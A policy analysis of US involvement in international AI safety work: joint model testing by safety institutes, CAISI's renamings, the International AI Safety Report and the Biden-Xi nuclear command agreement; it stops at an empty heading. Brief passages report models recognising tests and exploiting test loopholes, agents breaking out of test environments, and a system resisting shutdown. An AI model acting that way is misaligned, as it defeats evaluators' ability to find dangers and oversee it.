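Reproducibility means that another tester can repeat an assessment and get the same result. The network had already found out how hard this is. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and described the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They chose a model whose weights anyone can download and used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions:

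- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. A model that answers them anyway is "hallucinating", or making something up.
- MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in fourteen languages.

None of these tests measures a dangerous ability, and the institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The institutes wanted to learn how to test models together rather than to evaluate Llama.

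| Test | Singapore | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

An F1 score combines two things: how much of what the model says is right, and how much of the right answer it gives.

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 percentage points lower. The institutes exchanged code, read the model's answers together and found two causes. They had used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the teams fixed the code.

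The gap on the reading test came from differences in the testers' instructions, not from an error. British and Singaporean testers gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time writing detailed instructions for this particular test. The model scored almost ten points higher in the American test than in the British one, on the same questions.

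This would matter a great deal if governments agreed on a threshold for dangerous knowledge, such as a share of correct answers to questions about pathogens above which a model counts as a severe risk. Judging by the reading test, the same model might exceed the threshold when tested in Washington but not in London. Relying on the lower score would be the more dangerous mistake, because a determined terrorist may put as much effort into the instructions as the American testers did. The institutes thought that testers should agree on methods beforehand and report a range of scores from different approaches.

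Only the Americans ran the fourteen-language test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The Americans gave it examples of reasoning only in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help with future tests.

### Later tests without the United States

In its next exercise, the network again tested models in different languages, this time on how well they follow safety rules. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States was the only member not listed.

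The department does not explain the American absence in its account, which is dated 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Some of the preparation must have happened while Biden was still president, so the change of administration is at most part of the explanation.

A further exercise covered AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions on their own. The members looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. They aimed to improve the tests rather than rank models, because a tester who checks only an agent's final answer can miss harmful actions along the way. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* again lists the other nine members but not the United States.

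These two absences are the best evidence that the United States withdrew from part of the network's work. American officials helped lead the test that used school mathematics and reading questions, but were absent from the tests that dealt with safeguards and cyberattacks.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The heading of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI remained part of NIST.

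Lutnick wanted CAISI's evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. CAISI would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and defend American interests against "burdensome" regulation abroad. It would be the industry's main government contact for testing. It would help write voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with developers, according to the research organization SSTI.

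Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, interpreted the change favourably and included a statement describing "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the renaming marked a turn from reducing long-term risks toward innovation, speed and global competition.

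Carvao is right about the stated purpose. Under Biden, the institute was also supposed to write guidance on algorithmic discrimination, which is not among Lutnick's three examples. But the new remit is not obviously weaker on catastrophic risk. All three examples are among the gravest dangers, and two match what ministers in Seoul had called severe. Someone worried only about AI-designed pathogens might even prefer Lutnick's list to Harris's "full spectrum".

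The word "demonstrable" could matter more, because Lutnick's wording allows two interpretations. If it means that somebody must already have shown that the danger exists, CAISI would have little reason to study loss of control, a disputed danger that Lutnick did not mention among his examples. If it only means that testers should be able to measure the danger, a test for self-copying would qualify.

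### The network drops "safety"

*AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the members met in Canada in July 2025 and agreed to keep working together even though their governments' approaches were diverging. The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo that members had discussed a new name, since Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, but some members opposed it. He also said Britain would take over leadership from the United States after November.

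In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego, with CAISI as host, and this time the change went through. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported a similar explanation.

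Washington probably welcomed the new name, which fits its preference for standards over safety. But it is unclear who proposed it, and Britain had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The handover is also weak evidence of withdrawal, because the United States had been only the "inaugural" chair, kept the post for most of Trump's first year back in office and then hosted the meeting at which the change took effect.

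NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) emphasizes that CAISI founded the network in November 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. It says the United States takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Raimondo had said something similar in 2024, when she wanted societies that respect human rights to write the rules. The Trump administration kept the aim of leading allies on technical standards but left out the "very real dangers" that she had given as a reason.

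### What the renamed network publishes

The network's recent work is mostly about evaluation methods. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which appear in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by UK AISI. The members agreed that testers should decide beforehand what they want to find out, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check for errors, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Much of this addresses problems the American, British and Singaporean testers ran into in 2024.

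The members did not agree on whether a test needs a "risk model", an account of how the tested ability could lead to harm in the real world. Some participants pointed out that testers do not always measure risk, for example when they use public benchmarks. The school mathematics test of 2024 had no risk model either. But the members had set out in San Francisco to build a shared basis for assessing risk, and fifteen months later they were discussing whether a test had to consider risk at all.

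In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, who do not work for the developer. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make scores comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep records. It links these practices to "trusted adoption" of AI, much as the G7 had done with the OECD's reporting framework.

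According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, an American document. Singapore, Canada and France wrote the three papers that accompanied the guidance. The Canadian institute argued for openness about methods but thought testers should hold back sensitive details, including data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

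If members follow the Canadian advice, they will publish least about their most important tests for catastrophic risk, which makes the network hard to judge from outside. A shortage of published results on weapons is therefore poor evidence that nobody is testing for weapons risks.

### CAISI's troubles in 2026

CAISI continued to evaluate models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and it agreed to help the government assess AI systems before buying them, according to NIST. NIST also posted an item about GLM-5.3 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in August. Attention to Chinese models fits Lutnick's instruction to examine adversaries' systems, but the most capable models in 2026 are American.

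The administration hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In August members of Congress asked why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

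In the autumn the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its remit hardly changed. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is still the industry's main contact in the government for testing, but the systems to be tested are now called "commercial SI systems".

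The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing research. This is slightly overstated, because NIST has since the renaming published CAISSI's advice on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation. The advice is closely related to loss of control, and followed a year in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. On 28 October the company Scale also published DualChem, a benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI that should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Neither publication replaces a public report on how a particular American model performed, which Congress had asked about.

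So American testers still study many of the same subjects. The evidence for withdrawal is stronger on money, staff and openness, though it is not clear that the administration intended all of it. The White House seems to want more control over the centre, which suggests that it considers the centre important. In October it planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run the centre.

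Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. This also matters to other members of the network, because most frontier models are American and the American institute is best placed to test them before release. If its results have to pass through the White House first, the other nine members will have more reason to rely on Britain.

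## Has the United States backed the International AI Safety Report?

The United States had a nominee on the panel that advised the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and it still had one that July, under Trump. When the second edition came out in February 2026, the United States was the only one of the panel's 30 countries not listed. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the work, said Washington had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He did not give a reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment.

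"Backed" is a loose word for what the other governments did, because no government formally approves the report.

### What a seat on the panel means

After the Bletchley summit, Britain asked Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to lead the survey that the governments there had supported. He and a team of researchers summarise the published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it poses and how people might reduce them, but they do not recommend policies. The British AI institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal, and the British state owns the copyright. But Bengio wrote in his foreword to the first full edition that the British government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

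The Expert Advisory Panel consists of people nominated by the governments that Britain invited to Bletchley Park, plus representatives of the EU, the UN and, since the first full edition, the OECD. For the interim edition, panel members helped decide the scope and later commented on the full draft. The writers decide the final content and incorporate comments "where appropriate".

The UK government says its guiding principles for the report drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas their nominees to Bengio's panel cannot block any of the report's text.

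A nomination shows that a government wanted to see the drafts and comment on them, not that it agrees with the findings, let alone accepts international rules. Every edition has a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The 2026 edition adds that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any regulatory approach.

Two other details of the arrangement matter for the American case. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a web notice listing the panel, says that members "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries. This is a mild duty, but a government that disliked the findings might not want an official to have it. Nominees can also disagree in public. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes procedures that let the writers note dissenting views in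 the text, and the interim edition has a section called "Differing views". An unhappy government could therefore object without leaving.

The word "backed" probably comes from the launch publicity. In its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) described the second edition as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" with nominees from many countries. Saying that the countries themselves backed the report overstates what they did.

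### Who took part from the United States

The interim edition appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists 75 contributors, including Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce, the American nominee. Paul Christiano was a senior adviser only until he joined the US AI Safety Institute, so his name is not evidence that the institute took part.

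Khan was again the US nominee for the first full edition. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 96 experts and gives 5 December 2024 as the date writing ended. Khan's role is therefore evidence only about the Biden administration, even though the edition came out in the month of Trump's inauguration.

The Trump administration initially kept the seat. The panel notice, last updated on 4 July 2025, lists Abby Warren, the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, as the American nominee. Khan was still the nominee in January, so the department probably chose Warren after Trump took office. It did so when Lutnick had just removed "safety" from the name of the department's own institute. Warren is a lawyer, which may mean that the department cared more about the report's wording than its science, but one job title is weak evidence.

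China nominated an academic, Yi Zeng, for the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Japan nominated a Sony executive. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official each time, so its participation is better evidence of its government's position than China's is.

By then the field was moving too fast for one edition a year. OpenAI had announced a much stronger model, o3, after the first full edition was written but before it was published, and Bengio had to add a note about it. In late 2025 his team published two shorter updates (both Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The October update covers new capabilities and their risks, and the November update covers safeguards. Neither names the nominees, but both give the panel as 30 countries plus the UN, the EU and the OECD. The July list also had 30 countries, including the United States, so Washington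 was presumably still on the panel in November, unless the team had carried over an old number.

The 2026 edition changed the wording to "over 30 countries and international organisations". It lists 29 countries and the same three organisations, so the total exceeds 30 only if the organisations are counted. Every country that had a nominee in January 2025 is listed except the United States.

| Edition | US government nominee | Countries on the panel |
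|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce | 30 |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce | 30 |
| Panel for the second edition, as of July 2025 | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce | 30 |
| Updates, October and November 2025 | No nominees named | 30 |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | None | 29 |

China still has a nominee on the panel advising Bengio and colleagues on the Safety Report, but the United States does not. Their positions were reversed at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, where the United States joined texts on testing and severe risks that China did not. The American seat was the only one on the panel to go from filled to empty. Australia had not yet chosen a nominee in July 2025, but it later appointed Liming Zhu of its science agency, CSIRO.

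Americans outside government remained as involved as before. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley helped write the 2026 edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of it, as they had for the first full edition in 2025. OpenAI, which had not reviewed the 2025 edition, joined them. Amazon and xAI reviewed neither edition. The Commerce Department was the only US agency that ever had a nominee, so no US agency contributed after it dropped out.

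### What the 2026 edition says about the gravest risks

Bengio and colleagues argue that AI's growing scientific ability has increased the danger of its misuse for biological weapons. According to the November update, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added tighter security, limits on how people could use the models, and real-time monitoring as a precaution in 2025. The update describes these measures as the companies reported them.

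The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer because some of it comes from real crimes. Underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools to people who could not build them. Bengio told Transformer in an interview (*Yoshua Bengio*) that AI's ability to help hackers had grown much faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

The new evidence on loss of control is that models more often recognise when they are being tested and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its developer may release it without knowing about a dangerous ability. The October update based this evidence on a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories, and described its implications for ordinary use as uncertain. Bengio went further in the Transformer interview, saying that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", but the 2026 edition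 does not find that current systems could escape human control.

The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If officials act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work. If they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. The report does not tell governments which mistake to prefer, but Lutnick's instruction that CAISI should concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, read strictly, amounts to a choice to wait.

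### Why Washington declined to sign

Nearly everything public about the refusal comes from Bengio, who confirmed it around the launch on 3 February 2026. The panel list supports his account of the outcome. He also said that American officials commented on drafts and then withheld their agreement. Warren's presence on the July list fits that account, but no American official has confirmed it. The meaning of "sign" is also unclear, since the earlier editions have no government signatures. Most likely the Commerce Department did not want its nominee listed.

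The report went ahead without American support, but Bengio said that in understanding AI, "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

The Trump administration declined to sign an edition closer to its own priorities than the one Biden's nominee had advised on, so dislike of the content does not easily explain the decision. For 2026 the writers narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first full edition had covered. They did this partly to complement the UN's separate scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The new edition has a chapter on biological and chemical weapons and another on cybersecurity, the three dangers Lutnick had given as examples for CAISI. The administration might still have objected to other material,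 including the chapters on loss of control, jobs and threats to human autonomy, but its nominee could have asked the writers to record a dissent.

The refusal may also have been part of a general withdrawal from international bodies. The United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, weeks before the report's launch. But it continued some cooperation on AI. The Commerce Department, which had held the panel seat, also houses CAISI, which had hosted the network of testing institutes in San Diego the previous December. The network published its points of agreement on how to evaluate models, with American support, in the same month the Safety Report came out.

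A more specific explanation would account for both decisions. An agreement on how to run a test commits nobody to a view of how dangerous AI is, but a scientific assessment that lists government nominees can be used to argue for rules later, even if it recommends none. The IPCC's assessments have been used this way in climate negotiations, and Bengio would welcome something similar for AI. Speaking to Transformer as a researcher rather than as chair, he said that growing evidence of risk made him more optimistic that countries would work together, and that an international agreement was in their "rational interest", as it had been with nuclear weapons. An administration that rejects global governance of AI has some reason to keep its name off a document that might help bring it about. This is a guess about motives, and officials may simply have let the matter lapse.

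The practical disadvantage to the United States is modest. American officials can still read the report, and American companies and academics still influence the drafts. But the government has given up its chance to comment on the scope of the next edition, and nobody in Washington now has the job of promoting the findings there.

Although the United States refused to back the report, it has acknowledged some of the risks the report describes. In May 2026, less than four months after the launch, the American delegation in Paris agreed with the rest of the G7 that malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical and biological weapons.

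## What did Biden and Xi agree about AI and nuclear weapons?

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments announced the agreement in almost identical words. It does not cover the systems that warn of an attack or help choose targets, and neither government can check that the other is keeping to it. Almost a year later, Trump's diplomats restated the promise in broader terms while explaining their vote against a UN resolution on the subject.

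### How AI could lead to a nuclear mistake

A country's nuclear command system is the network of sensors, computers, communication links and people it uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. AI in that network could do great harm even without the authority to launch weapons.

Suppose software analysing satellite data wrongly identifies something harmless as a missile launch, with high confidence. Another program uses the report to rank the president's options, and advisers have a few minutes to discuss them. The officers on duty might once have doubted the alarm, but after years of accurate reports they no longer question the software, a habit known as automation bias. The president then gives the order, and the result is a catastrophe even though a human made the decision.

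The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the United States opposed, describes a similar danger. It expresses concern that AI could distort the information leaders rely on and leave them less time to act, particularly when deciding whether to launch. It also raises the concern that malfunctions, intruders, biased data and hallucinations could have "serious and catastrophic outcomes", such as accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It does not estimate how likely this is, and probably nobody outside the nuclear states can, since those states keep the details of their command systems secret.

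AI could also prevent a mistake, for instance by recognising a false alarm that a tired officer would believe. Trump's diplomats tend to stress the benefits. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the Assembly's disarmament committee (the First Committee), they said AI would make commanders better informed and "improve international stability".

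### What the United States had already promised

The United States promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions before it asked China to do the same. It made that promise with Britain and France in 2022, and the three still use much the same wording. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) commits them to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" should include warning systems and advice to the president, and "executing" should include the orders that follow.

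On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. He urged China and Russia to make the same declaration, as Torode (2024) also reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*. Dean spoke only of the decision itself, so he was asking the two countries for less than Washington had promised with its allies.

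### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi first discussed AI on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) confirms the plan for talks but does not mention risks. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" because neither side had explained the format or scope of the talks. The presidents made no joint statement about AI and nuclear weapons at Woodside.

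The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, twelve days after Dean's appeal. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which included officials from the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists no defence officials from either country and does not mention nuclear weapons, so the nuclear promise probably came mostly from other negotiations.

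At the Geneva talks, American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), and the Chinese delegation protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on AI, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Both sides still described the discussion as constructive.

### Three accounts of Lima

Biden and Xi did not issue a joint statement in Lima, where both were attending the APEC summit. The White House published an account of their meeting, and China's foreign ministry published two the following day. The ministry's main account is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson added more detail in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

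| Subject | White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) | China's main account | Chinese spokesperson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
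| Dangers of AI | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | No mention of risks or safety | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Military AI in general | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The American and Chinese accounts match almost word for word on nuclear weapons. The slight difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" means little, because the Chinese texts are translations and the spokesperson used the American verb. China's main account says less about the rest of the AI discussion. In it, Xi calls AI a global challenge, but it doesn't show that Beijing was willing to discuss AI's dangers and military uses, as the spokesperson's account does.

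None of the three sentences about nuclear weapons contains the words "artificial intelligence", but the sentences around them make the subject clear. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also called the agreement a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The presidents affirmed only a "need" for human control. They do not promise in either account that their forces will maintain it, though nearly all readers would understand the sentence as a promise.

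### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence covers one moment, the choice to use nuclear weapons. The president in the example above would have complied with it fully. Comparing it with the allies' formula and the UN resolution shows how much of the process it omits:

| | Lima, 2024 | United States, Britain and France | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and advice to leaders | Not covered | Covered where critical to "informing" the decision | Covered as part of the command system |
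| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sending and carrying out the order | Not covered | Covered where critical to "executing" the decision | Covered as part of the command system |
| Publishing national policies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Urged |
| Checking compliance | None | None | None; states may volunteer information |

Targeting is harder to classify. A military might use AI to draw up target lists long before any crisis, and a president under pressure would then choose among plans shaped by software. The allies could say this counts as "informing" a decision, but Biden and Xi did not address it.

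Biden and Xi also did not define human control. A leader makes the decision whether they study an AI recommendation for an hour or approve it in twenty seconds. A minimum time for deliberation, or a rule that people must confirm a warning using separate sources, would go further than the agreement but would also reveal more about how each country plans to fight.

Compliance would be difficult to verify even with good will. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to learn whether software influences a launch decision, they would need access to some of a country's most secret computer systems, which neither government is likely to offer. The promise therefore depends on each side's strong interest in not letting a machine start a nuclear war.

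### A breakthrough, or an easy promise?

Sullivan said Lima was the first time the two countries had made this statement. It was also the first time China had made it at all, according to WBJB's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a text on military AI that included the allies' promise on nuclear weapons. The United States and about 60 other governments had endorsed it. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, he said he could not speak for China, but that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one.

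Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called the result "a big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* was more restrained, noting that the American account largely repeated the one from Woodside apart from this "one notable development".

Sullivan's own remarks could support scepticism about the agreement. He did not believe there was an imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and promising not to do something you have no wish to do is a small concession. The United States conceded even less, because the promise was narrower than its existing policy. Biden also had only two months left in office. When asked whether the incoming administration would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had "no assurances of any kind".

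He defended the agreement by warning that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything", and he thought the obvious proposition about human control was a good place to start. He also distinguished reducing the risk of nuclear mistakes from arms control, which limits the number of weapons and where countries put them, so the agreement was never supposed to constrain either arsenal.

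His defence is reasonable but limited. China made a promise it had recently declined to make elsewhere, and such promises are easiest to obtain before any general wants to break them. But there is no public evidence that either country changed a warning system, procedure or plan because of it. "Breakthrough" seems too strong a word for a statement that required so little of either country, though the commitment has outlasted the Biden administration. In October 2025 Trump's diplomats called human control a "long-standing commitment", and in November 2026 Trump and Xi reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions generally.

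### The Political Declaration and the REAIM meetings

Diplomacy on military AI covers more than nuclear weapons. Governments used to focus mainly on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human orders. Since 2023 they have given more attention to military AI as a whole, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

Much of this diplomacy takes place at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) meetings. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, and both the United States and China joined its call to action. The Biden administration also launched its own text there, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

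The first version of the Political Declaration included the allies' promise on nuclear decisions. The United States dropped it from the revised version it opened to other governments that November. It may have wanted to avoid an argument with countries that oppose nuclear weapons and dislike texts that seem to accept them, though this is a guess. As a result, Washington's main international statement on military AI no longer mentioned nuclear weapons.

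The revised Declaration is mostly about preventing accidents. Governments that endorse it agree that armed forces should:

- review military AI for compliance with international law
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- train the people who use a system to understand its limits and avoid automation bias
- test systems throughout their working lives
- be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways

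The last item is a modest safeguard against loss of control, although a government could meet it with an off switch that fails if the system resists. The Declaration has no means of checking what armed forces do, and neither China nor Russia endorsed it.

At the next REAIM meeting, which South Korea hosted in September 2024, the United States accepted the text and China turned it down. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

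Three months before the American refusal in Spain, Trump's diplomats had rejected UN work on military AI but said, in the United States' *Explanation of vote* on a general resolution about the subject, that they would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The REAIM meetings take place outside the UN and their texts are voluntary, so the venue does not explain the refusal. Either the administration objected to something in the text, or its willingness to cooperate outside the UN did not extend to a declaration with dozens of signatories.

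### The 2025 vote on AI in nuclear command

Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear command systems in October 2025, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the UN record, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, as RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, points out.

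In the resolution, governments took note of the promise that Biden and Xi had made in Lima and urged other countries to make similar ones. The United States voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

The resolution's main demand is that states keep human control and oversight over their nuclear command systems, including any AI in them, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. Governments also urged nuclear states to publish policies saying that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not binding, so a vote in favour would have placed no legal duty on the United States.

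France delivered the explanation in the First Committee on 31 October 2025 for itself, Britain and the United States. It criticized the resolution in one sentence, saying the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution's paragraph on benefits covers nuclear disarmament, such as using AI to verify that states are giving up weapons, but not better warning of an attack.

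That is still a weak reason for rejecting a demand that the three governments said they already met, and they may have had others that they did not state. The resolution's opening paragraph calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and all three rely on nuclear deterrence. They might also have disliked the request to publish more about their command systems, although it applies only "without prejudice to national security". The Trump administration's separate *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear resolutions gives no further reason and refers readers to the joint statement. It mostly concerns other resolutions and blames China and Russia for the lack of progress on disarmament.

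Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on two paragraphs. One appears to be the passage on hallucinations and "catastrophic outcomes", which the Assembly kept by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. These are only totals, so they don't show whether the United States objected to the description of the danger or only to what governments wanted done about it.

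American diplomats were much blunter about the general resolution on military AI, which the Assembly passed by 167 votes to 5. They said the United States would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and warned of a "global governance regime" over American soldiers. They did not make this argument about the nuclear text. Britain and France shared the American position on that text, so the United States seems to have objected more because it is a nuclear power than because Trump is hostile to the UN. A Democratic administration might well have voted the same way.

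### What followed in 2026

The UN acted on the general resolution despite opposition to it. In June 2026, governments and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first UN-sponsored exchange on military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

At a conference in November, governments compromised on autonomous weapons by agreeing only to hold more talks on new rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The United States can reject such rules and still keep its nuclear promise, which does not stop it from building conventional weapons that choose their own targets.

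The narrow idea in the Lima sentence, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, has since gained support. On 19 October 2026 India, which had abstained in 2025, told the First Committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In early December the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported. The United States rejects the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but it had promised four years earlier to keep its own weapons under human control.

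## How much did the Biden-era commitments say and do about catastrophic risk?

Biden's officials were much more willing to describe a catastrophe in international texts than to promise anything about preventing one. The United States joined eight main texts on AI in 2023 and 2024, and governments named a catastrophic harm in four of them. They set a deadline for work on limits only in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and they seem to have missed it. The only text that could create legal duties is a human rights treaty that has not entered into force.

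### Five tests for eight texts

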